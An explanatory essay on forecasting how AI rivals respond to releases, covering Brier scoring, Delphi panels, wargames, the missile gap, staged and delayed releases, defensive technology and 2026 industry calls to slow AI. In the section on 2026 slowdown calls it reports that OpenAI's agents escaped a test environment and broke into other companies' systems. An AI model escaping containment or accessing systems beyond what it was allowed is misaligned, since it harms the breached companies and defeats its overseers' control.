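Vague wording makes forecasts hard to compare or score. If the question is whether "a competitor" will respond, one forecaster may say 95 percent because some company is bound to, while another says 40 percent because she is thinking of Google. "Launch" is also ambiguous. Google announced Bard on 6 February but didn't let the public sign up until 21 March, so a forecast that Google would launch a chatbot by the end of February was right or wrong depending on which event counts as the launch.

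The deadline has to be the same calendar date for every option. If the question instead asked whether Google would act within six months of GPT-4's release, a March release would give Google until September, but a September release would give it until the following March, a year after the forecast. That extra time could make the probability higher for the September release even if the delay slowed Google down.

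Forecasts should also cover a later date. If a delay lowers the chance that a rival launches by September from 80 to 60 percent, but lowers the chance of a launch by the following March only from 95 to 94 percent, its main effect is to postpone the rival's launch by a few months. Those months may still be valuable if somebody uses them to finish safety tests.

Launch dates also cover only part of what OpenAI meant by acceleration risk. To forecast changes in safety standards, an assessor could ask whether the rival will give outside testers fewer weeks with its next model than with its last one. Companies don't always disclose this, and a forecast that nobody can check is of little use, so the assessor may have to ask about something easier to observe, such as whether the rival will publish its test results on launch day.

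Forecasters also need to know why the developer would choose each option, because the choice can reveal information about the rival. Suppose a rival has a 90 percent chance of launching by the deadline if its model is nearly ready and a 50 percent chance if it isn't, whatever the developer does. Suppose forecasters also expect the developer to learn which is true, then release immediately if the rival is nearly ready and wait if it isn't. A sensible forecaster will answer 90 percent for an immediate release and 50 percent for a delay. Waiting has no effect on the rival in this example, but an assessor could mistake the 40-point difference for a benefit of waiting. The assessor can avoid this mistake by telling forecasters to imagine that the developer will decide by tossing a coin.

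### Scoring a forecast when only one option happens

Suppose a forecaster says that a rival has an 80 percent chance of launching in the next six months if the developer releases its model immediately, and a 60 percent chance if the developer delays. The developer releases immediately, and the rival launches in the fourth month.

The usual way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form it is:

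(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. It would have scored 0.64 if the rival had not launched.

The forecast of 60 percent can't be scored because the developer didn't delay. If it had, the forecast would have scored 0.16 if the rival launched anyway and 0.36 if it didn't. The missing score matters because the developer wanted to know how much delaying would change the chance of the rival launching. The table compares three forecasters who gave the same forecast for the option the developer chose.

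| Forecaster | Chance of a launch after immediate release | Chance after delay | Predicted effect of delay | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points less likely | 0.04 |
| B | 80% | 80% | None | 0.04 |
| C | 80% | 95% | 15 points more likely | 0.04 |

Forecaster C may believe that a delay would tempt the rival to move first. All three forecasters get the same score, although they would give the developer contradictory advice.

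A single score is a weak test, even for the option that happened, because honest probabilities reliably score better only over many questions. Someone who said 99 percent would have scored 0.0001 and beaten all three. But if the true chance was 80 percent, that person would average about 0.196 over many similar questions, while someone who kept saying 80 percent would average 0.16. The assessor can add questions about other rivals, acts and dates, but the answers will be related, since one piece of news can make several companies hurry at once. Twenty questions about one release are therefore a weaker test than twenty unrelated questions.

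Past releases allow a rough comparison between releasing a model and delaying it, because some developers have waited and others haven't. But developers tend to delay the models that worry them most, and rivals may respond differently to those models for reasons other than the delay. A randomized experiment would avoid this problem. For example, a company could randomly choose whether to announce each of 40 minor updates with a press event or a short note, then count how often rivals responded within a month. The company would learn something about the effect of publicity, but much less about the effect of holding back its most powerful model for half a year, which no company will decide at random.

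Forecasters' scores are still worth collecting. Predicting correctly what rivals did shows some understanding of them, which is a reason, though not a strong one, to listen to the same forecaster about what those rivals would have done in other circumstances.

### Expert panels and the Delphi method

An assessor can ask people who know the technology or the rivals well instead of people with good forecasting records. Their views are hard to combine in a meeting, because the most senior person often settles the matter. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method during the Cold War to avoid this problem. Experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds.

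Suppose five experts in a Delphi exercise put the chance of a rival's launch at 30, 50, 60, 60 and 90 percent. The expert who answered 90 explains that the rival has already booked its advertising. In the next round the answers are 70, 75, 80, 80 and 90, so the median has risen from 60 to 80 and the range has shrunk from 60 points to 20. The forecast has improved if the booking is real, but if it was a rumour, the same numbers mean that the panel has become more confident and less accurate. Agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise shows that the experts have heard the same arguments, which may be wrong.

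A panel can also dwell on a technology's direct effects and never reach the question of how rivals will respond. Aspen Digital's *Second and Third Order Effects of A.I* describes a two-and-a-half-day workshop in August 2024 for people from technology, universities, philanthropy and the arts. They first traced the indirect effects of older inventions, such as home air conditioning and the washing machine, and did this well. When they turned to AI, they kept returning to its direct effects on work, democracy and the media, and to what could be done about them soon. The organisers attributed this partly to hindsight, which makes old chains of cause and effect easy to see, and partly to participants still coming to terms with what AI was already doing.

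Participants in the workshop, which wasn't a Delphi exercise, discussed competition between companies and with China, but they described a race already under way. An assessor who asks a panel about "the effects of this technology" may get a long list that includes no reactions from rivals. It is better to take the direct effect as given and ask only about the next move, such as what panelists would do if the product had just taken a tenth of their customers.

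### Devil's toy box analysis

Forecasters can only put probabilities on events that somebody has thought of. Fox (2018), in *Putting the Lid on the Devil's Toy Box*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, offers a procedure for thinking of them and putting them in order. Fox worked for the US immigration enforcement agency, and his concern was new technology that would give ordinary people destructive abilities that only governments and large laboratories used to have. His procedure has seven steps:

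1. Scan for technologies likely to reach the market in the next five to ten years.
2. Assemble a team.
3. Brainstorm short scenarios in which someone misuses one of them.
4. Have the team attack the scenarios to find their weaknesses.
5. Rank the scenarios.
6. Write up the worst of them, the "Deadly Dozen", in detail.
7. Rank those again.

Fox borrows from Delphi, prediction markets and other methods, and he wants science fiction writers on the team. He argues that they make their living inventing technologies and imagining how rebels and terrorists would use them, which most officials never have to do.

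The procedure ranks scenarios from most to least destructive but doesn't measure how much worse one is than the next. Fox describes it as a ranking tool that shouldn't be used to justify a budget unless somebody validates its assumptions.

To use it for races, an assessor would have to have the team rank scenarios by how soon and how strongly a particular rival would respond. By Fox's standard, a home-made virus ranks far above a popular chatbot, but the chatbot might lead five companies to speed up their own work, while the virus may not lead any company or government to do so. Step three would also have to start from the rival's reaction instead of from a crime.

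### Role-play

Games follow a rivalry further than a list of scenarios, which stops after one or two moves, because each player has to respond to what the others have just done. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game about the future of AI, developed over two years and tried out at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. The paper calls the method promising, based on preliminary findings.

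Intelligence Rising is a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. In those games, races between companies almost always followed when their research was public. No team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these tended to come under strain.

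The most useful part of a simulation game for an assessor is probably the sequence of moves rather than the outcome. If players who represent a government repeatedly respond to a company's breakthrough by taking control of the company or stealing its model, for example, that reaction deserves a proper forecast.

How often an outcome occurs in the games does not show how likely it is in the real world. All 43 games came from the same designers, whose rules determine how much a player gains from a lead and how often carelessness causes a disaster. The facilitators who observed the patterns also designed the game and wrote the paper, so they may have noticed what they expected to see. Players may also take more risks than real developers would, because a disaster in the game does not harm them. Real developers have sometimes been more careful than any team in the games. Anthropic, for example,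 restricted Mythos Preview and had earlier held back Claude.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not anticipate ChatGPT, although they had been running games for about two years when it appeared. A game covers only the possibilities its designers and players think of, and none of them had thought of a free chatbot that would set off a commercial race within weeks.

These methods complement one another. A team can use something like Fox's procedure to find the releases worth worrying about, a game to discover moves that nobody had listed, and forecasters with good records to estimate the probability of each move. Delphi suits cases where the relevant knowledge is scattered among specialists who would defer to one another if they met in person. Only the forecasters' answers can be scored, and only if the assessor has turned the moves into questions with names and dates.

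### Language models in the players' seats

Experts are expensive and a wargame takes hours, but language models could play the rivals and run the game a thousand times. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) tests whether models can stand in for experts. Researchers at Stanford had 214 national security experts play a wargame in teams about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and then had language models simulate the teams' responses.

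The models and the experts chose broadly similar responses but differed on individual actions. The models also differed from one another, so the choice of model could change the result. When the models simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated players got along implausibly well.

The most serious problem was that the simulated decisions did not differ significantly when the researchers told the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. An assessor wants to know how a particular rival will act, and that often depends on whether a cautious person or a reckless one is in charge. A simulation that produces much the same decisions for both can't predict a particular rival's behaviour, and running it a thousand times would make the average more precise but no more relevant to that rival.

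Those models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may simulate their assigned roles better. Before relying on a simulation, an assessor can cheaply repeat the test by changing the character of the rival's leader from one extreme to the other and seeing whether the decisions change. If they do, the assessor still needs some human players to check whether their decisions change in the same way.

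### The record of past forecasts

Long-range forecasts of military technology have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed predictions made in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and found their accuracy "respectably high". Accuracy varied considerably between technologies for gathering and processing information and those with mainly physical effects, so a good overall record does not guarantee accurate forecasts for either kind.

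This is encouraging for the early steps of a screen, where the assessor asks what a technology will be able to do. It is weaker support for forecasts of rivals, because a rival's decision to build a missile can depend on one person and one meeting, while the missile's range depends on physics and engineering, which change slowly. Kott and Perconti also relied on published forecasts, and they recommend continually making and checking new ones, with methods similar enough that people can compare the results.

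A well-known failure to forecast a rival is the missile gap, the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The belief rested partly on Khrushchev's boasts and partly on an August 1958 estimate by American intelligence agencies that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in service some time in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The agencies were estimating what Soviet industry could produce if its leaders wanted it to, but politicians and journalists treated the estimate as a forecast of what it would produce. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

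Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of their first missile, which was clumsy and slow to fuel, and to wait for a better one. Studying Soviet factories would not have revealed this decision. Photographs from the first American spy satellites helped settle the question, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

An assessor can easily confuse what an AI company can do with what it will do. "Baidu has enough chips to train a model this large by March" is a statement about capacity. Whether Baidu will train the model depends on what else it wants to do with the chips. An assessment should treat these as separate questions and make clear which one each number refers to.

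Forecasts of AI have mostly underestimated progress, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues note about experts and forecasters generally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists gave an average chance of 8.6 percent that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. People with outstanding forecasting records gave it 2.3 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. On this question, the two groups' Brier scores, where lower is better, are about 0.84 and 0.95. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

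Knowledge of the field helped more than a good forecasting record on this question. A single question is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about OpenAI's method of choosing forecasters. The result also matters for predicting rivals, because someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving will probably underestimate how soon a competitor can catch up, and so how soon it will respond.

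Checking the forecasts often against new evidence and changing them quickly would have helped in both cases. No simple correction works for both kinds of error. Adding a year to every estimate, for example, would have helped with the missiles but made the mathematics forecasts worse.

### How a forecast can help cause a race

A published forecast can change what rivals do, because they may read it and act on it. Suppose companies A and B both plan to launch a model in a year, after three months of safety tests. A respected analyst hears a rumour and publishes a forecast that gives B an 80 percent chance of launching within six months. A's directors respond by cutting their tests to three weeks and launching in the fifth month. When B sees this, it abandons its original plan and launches in the sixth month.

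The forecast earns an excellent Brier score of 0.04. Yet without it, the chance that B would launch in that period might have been 10 percent. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it compares the forecast only with what happened. The unobserved option here is again what's missing, namely what would have happened if the analyst had kept quiet.

Something similar may have happened after the missile gap. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large nuclear arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviet Union was planning. American officials had planned for the missiles the Soviets might build, which also helps to explain why the build-up continued after 1961, when they knew the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 had more intercontinental missiles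 than the United States. The forecast of a huge Soviet force came true roughly a decade late, after an American build-up that it had helped to justify. Soviet leaders had other reasons to expand, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so nobody can say how much of the expansion the forecast caused.

People with a stake in a forecast can make the problem worse. The US Air Force, which stood to receive much of the money for American missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet ones. A company that wants lighter regulation or more money from its investors likewise has a reason to believe that its rival is about to overtake it. An assessor should find out who supplied the evidence for an alarming forecast and what they would gain if people acted on it.

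A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts, and sometimes that is its purpose. If the analyst's warning had led A and B to agree on a minimum period for safety tests, neither would have launched early. The forecast would then have scored 0.64, which is poor for a prediction, even though it had been useful.

The wording of a forecast affects how a company responds to it. If company A's directors hear only that "B will probably launch by June," they have one obvious thing to do. They learn more from a conditional forecast, such as an 80 percent chance that B launches by June if A launches first and a 30 percent chance if A waits. They can then see that part of the threat comes from their own plans. OpenAI's published results were of this kind, since they covered how the company could reduce acceleration by changing its own launch.

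Keeping forecasts private avoids alarming rivals but also hides bad forecasting. OpenAI published the directions of its forecasts without numbers, which gave competitors little to react to but meant outsiders could not score them. A developer could get most of the benefits of both privacy and accountability by giving the full forecasts to an outside body before launch, with the questions and probabilities fixed, and publishing them after the last forecast deadline.

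## Choosing release terms that slow a race or favour defenders

To turn findings into a decision, an assessor can start from an immediate, full and well-advertised release, identify which finding makes it look dangerous, and look for the smallest change that would help. In the border example, selling the satellite-photograph model only to the large state was dangerous because it raised that state's lead over the medium state from 10 points to 22. Wider access would slow this race, because selling to all three states on the same day would cut the lead to one point and leave the medium state little reason to race.

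If a tool helps thieves more than banks, wider access would be a poor choice, but the developer has seven other options, which it can combine.

| Option | Finding that supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the technology | Attackers would gain a lot, no good defence exists and rivals are far behind | Users lose the benefits and the developer loses the income |
| Delay the release | Somebody has useful work to finish before rivals catch up | A competitor may win the customers |
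| Release it quietly | Publicity would alarm rivals more than the product itself | Fewer outsiders look for faults |
| Release it in stages | Early misuse would be visible, and the developer could still stop | Honest users have to wait too |
| Give defenders access first | Fixes can spread before copies do | Those left out have a reason to get their own |
| Build the defence first | A defence is feasible but nobody is paying for it | It takes time and money, and attackers may learn from it |
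| Coordinate with rivals | Each rival would slow down if the others did | Agreements are hard to check and may break competition law |

### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and thought that even demonstrating a powerful model could do so. It opened Claude to customers that month, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

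Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude did not prevent a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the New York Times later reported that some OpenAI executives had wanted to release a chatbot quickly because they feared a rival would do so first. If so, Anthropic's restraint did little to calm its main competitor, which was reacting to what it thought others might do. The delay may still have postponed the rush by up to half a year, because Claude might have had the same effect in mid-2022 that ChatGPT had in November, but nobody can check this.

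OpenAI gained the early users and the famous name. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals then copy the racing along with the safety practices, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that a company in second place can do this, but thinks its example has less force.

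A delay also does little good unless somebody uses the time. For this reason, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, rejects the 2023 calls to pause AI. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying the models for longer. He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong.

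### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text. It published only a small version at first because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It published larger versions in May and August. In November it published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

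In principle, a developer who releases a technology in stages can watch what people do with each version and stop if the results are bad. OpenAI released every stage of GPT-2, so the case doesn't show whether it would have stopped had the results been bad. The lack of misuse may mean that the model was harmless all along, or that the delay gave websites and researchers time to prepare.

OpenAI called its approach an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where people who find a flaw tell the software's maker before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how critics used the same comparison against OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan, a master's student at Brown University, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that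 such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were, and that this was a reason to let researchers study them.

A month is often long enough to fix software, but nobody could have restored the public's ability to spot fake reviews that quickly. A longer delay could be justified if a defence was on its way, but otherwise it would only have postponed the harm.

In August 2019, Gokaslan and another student published their own version of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. A third student, Connor Leahy, had said in June that he would publish a copy too, but changed his mind after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He wrote that developers should be able to take their time over such decisions. His copy was apparently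 much weaker than the original, so publishing it might not have mattered.

OpenAI also drew a lot of attention to GPT-2 by explaining why it was holding the model back. A quieter launch might have attracted fewer imitators, and the forecasters OpenAI consulted before releasing GPT-4 expected that a quieter launch would accelerate competition less. However, a company that says little about a model gives outsiders less chance to question its safety.

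### Developing defences first

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than everyone else, as Anthropic did with its restricted release of Mythos Preview. A developer can also build defences before it releases the technology. Companies with the most advanced models are well placed to do this. Pilz and colleagues expect those models to be useful for building defences against the weaker models that will soon be widespread, but warn that this may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers may have too large an advantage.

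Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this idea into a general principle in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They propose that governments, funders and companies change the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. The second group includes:

- safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, such as a better containment system for a nuclear reactor
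- defensive technologies, which protect people from it, such as a vaccine against a virus that someone might engineer
- substitutes, which provide the same benefit at less risk, such as solar power in place of coal

Suppose a dangerous method will arrive in five years and the defence against it in eight, which leaves people exposed for three years. Delaying the method by two years reduces the exposure to one year, and so does bringing the defence forward by two. Speeding up the defence is attractive during a race because one funder can pay for it without anyone else's agreement, whereas delay works only if every developer who could release the method waits.

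Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that the principle requires people to foresee which technologies will matter and to have some control over their timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can help even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a related approach called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants faster progress on technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims online. He argues that societies can govern themselves more freely where defence is easy, as the Swiss did with the help of their mountains.

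Buterin is more suspicious of central control than Sandbrink and colleagues are. A national system that inspected all internet traffic might stop many attacks, but it would also let the government watch everyone, so he prefers defences that people can run themselves. His approach suits household air filters better than a treaty on dangerous viruses, because a treaty needs enforcement.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a blunter rule in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Technology with both civilian and harmful uses should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They say the second group includes AI that could help terrorists make biological weapons or attack power grids. Engineered viruses can spread before anyone develops a treatment, and operators often go years without patching the software in power and water systems because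 they can't switch the systems off.

The first half of this rule can also slow a race. In the earlier example of missile defence, state A could strike first, destroy 80 of state B's 100 warheads and stop nearly all the rest with its 100 interceptors. Suppose B has the same interceptors and uses them to protect its missiles. About half of A's 100 warheads then get through and destroy about 40 of B's. When B fires its remaining 60, about 20 get past A's interceptors, as many as would have hit A if neither side had any. Spreading the defence therefore restores B's ability to retaliate.

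### Technologies that don't sort cleanly

One objection to all three proposals is that few technologies clearly favour attackers or defenders. An AI model that finds software flaws helps both, and a detector of fake articles can help a forger choose the most convincing ones. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a browser such as Chrome, which gets frequent updates, is easier to protect than a power station, so the same tool could favour defenders in one place and attackers in another. Their rule also doesn't clearly cover a technology that favours attackers but can't cause a catastrophe, such as a better lock pick.

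One reply is to sort releases instead of technologies, since the form of a release affects whom it helps. A developer could offer the fake-article detector as an online service that checks ten articles a day for each user. Readers would rarely reach that limit, but it would hinder a forger trying to test thousands of drafts.

Another reply is that differential technology development only requires judging what should come first. Someone who can't say whether AI favours attackers in general may still be confident that hospitals should get a fix for a security flaw before anyone publishes the flaw. Some technologies also fairly clearly favour defenders. Air filters, for example, are hard to use as weapons, and funding them would be worthwhile even if people never agreed on whether drones favour attackers or defenders.

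For many technologies, it is unclear whether they favour attackers or defenders. In these cases, it is usually better to choose release terms that the developer can reverse, such as an online service that it can switch off. The people classifying a technology may also be biased. A government, for example, will tend to call its own missile shield defensive. An assessor should therefore ask whether a rival would describe the technology in the same way.

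### The argument that someone else will release it anyway

Developers often argue that holding back a release is pointless because a competitor will soon release the same capability. An assessor can test this claim because it is about dates. Suppose developer A has a new capability now, B will have it in four months and C in nine, and each releases it when ready unless it chooses to wait.

| Who holds back | Until when | When the capability becomes widely available |
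|---|---|---|
| A alone | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| A alone | Month 6 | Month 4 |
| A and B | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| A and B | Month 12 | Month 9 |

If developer A alone holds back its release for six months and developer B is ready in four, A delays wide availability by at most four months. For the last two months, A loses customers to B without protecting anyone. The delay lasts until the first developer outside the arrangement is ready, and developers rarely know this date exactly. If B is equally likely to be ready in four months or in ten, a six-month wait by A delays wide availability by five months on average.

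A four-month delay can be worthwhile, but only if the defence makes progress during it. Suppose that once a capability is public, criminals use it to steal $10 million a month until the banks finish a defence, which takes five months. If A releases it immediately, criminals steal $50 million. If A instead tells the banks privately and waits until B releases it four months later, the banks need only one more month, and criminals steal $10 million. But if the banks can't start until they see real attacks, they still need five months after B's release, and the delay only postpones the $50 million loss.

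The assessor then has to subtract what users lose by waiting. If the technology would have saved hospitals $15 million a month, a four-month delay costs them $60 million, more than the $40 million it saves the banks. A private version for the hospitals might avoid most of that loss.

The calculation so far assumes that B's launch date is fixed, but A's decision might change it. Suppose B planned to skip two months of safety tests to keep up with A. If A announces that it will wait, B may run the tests and be ready in month 6, and A's six-month wait would then gain the full six months. B might also take longer if it can't learn from A's launch that the capability is possible. But B might instead see a chance to be first, drop more of its tests and launch in month 3. A's wait would then gain only three months, and the first version released would be less thoroughly tested.

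Which of these happens depends on why B is hurrying. B may slow down when the leader does if it is afraid of falling behind, but it will probably carry on if it mostly wants to satisfy its own customers. If being first brings a much larger prize than being second, B has more reason to take A's place. An assessor can use the five questions about a race to judge which of these reasons applies to B.

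The argument can also mislead all the developers even when it is true of each one. In the table, A and B could each say that restraint is pointless because the other will release anyway, yet together they could delay the capability by nine months. A common rule of the kind Shevlane and Dafoe recommend would avoid this problem, but a developer that only forecasts its competitors' behaviour will never propose one.

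### Calls to slow AI in 2026

AI companies used most of these arguments with one another in 2026. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version of the policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

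The change amounts to accepting the argument that someone else will do it anyway, at least when the race is close. It is consistent with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a small lead can't take many safety precautions without risking that lead. But it also removes an assurance that might have influenced others. If every company promises to stop only when it is well ahead, none will stop in a close race, which is when the model predicts the most danger.

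Interest in slowing AI development grew in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, and that the industry might have to slow down to let society prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a well-known puzzle from game theory.

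Suppose two companies score 3 each if both go slowly and 2 each if both rush, while a company that rushes alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and score 2, although both would have preferred 3. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, good intentions don't keep the companies from rushing.

If rushing alone is dangerous enough to be worth only 2.5, each company prefers to go slowly as long as it is confident that the other will too, so both mainly need a way to check on each other. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the people in charge believe that winning recklessly would be bad even for them.

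On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) gives the number of signatures as 1,324. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the aim and said that the world would probably need to slow AI progress at some point (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

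Amodei's September essay went further and called for a slowdown now. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and take the difficulty of checking them seriously.

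Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Amodei admitted that some kinds of coordination in the second step raise legal problems and would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also set a condition that China must not be able to overtake the United States during a slowdown, which he wants to ensure partly by restricting its access to advanced chips. Those restrictions might protect the American lead, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the plan is about safety.

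Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he considered the shift towards safety worthwhile despite its downsides. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also endorsed the call, but he thought companies were unlikely to slow their research, even if they could keep new capabilities from the public. If he is right, the public would see a slower race while the companies' private models advanced as fast as before.

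Governments were less willing. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". It also reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. These reports are second-hand, but they are consistent with a race in which both governments think relative position matters.

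The US government accepted some of the smaller measures. Later in September, it agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Trump signed an accord with leading AI companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the accord as the companies' commitment to police themselves.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Evaluators inside the companies address that suspicion for companies that let them in, but they can't see a secret military project. thezvi reports that even at the companies, evaluators have not received an employee's full access, partly because developers want to protect their trade secrets.

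### Pauses for safety and pauses to slow a race

Several companies delayed models in 2026, but a delay may not be meant to slow the race. To determine its purpose, an assessor can ask what would end it. A company that pauses for safety resumes when it has solved its own problem, whatever its competitors are doing. A pause meant to slow a race works only if competitors slow down too, so the company has little reason to keep pausing if they don't.

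OpenAI paused training for safety reasons after the Hugging Face breach. On 28 September, it also halted the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to concerns among OpenAI's own researchers. AISI published test results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 1 December, so the halt had not stopped OpenAI from developing its next model.

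Anthropic announced a longer list of measures on 30 November. It had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*). It paused the general release of new frontier models, although Scripps News notes that it had continued to update its best existing ones in the preceding months.

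Anthropic's pause was mainly for safety, but it also weakened the company's competitive position. Amodei puts the leading American companies no more than a few months apart and Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind. If the nearest American rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of Anthropic's lead but leaves it well ahead of the Chinese companies. The effect on the race depends on the rival, which might feel less pressure and add tests of its own, or see a chance to take the lead and work faster.

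Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait is meant to slow progress and keep people involved as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could grow.

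By itself, the rule would slow Anthropic only a little. If the company trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, and its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei has suggested that a law might require waits of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. With four models a year, those waits would total 240 to 360 days, so companies would have to do most of their research with older models or train new ones less often.

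A law would also apply to every American developer, so no company would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, likewise proposes shared safety standards. Neither proposal would bind Chinese developers. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would then build the most powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.
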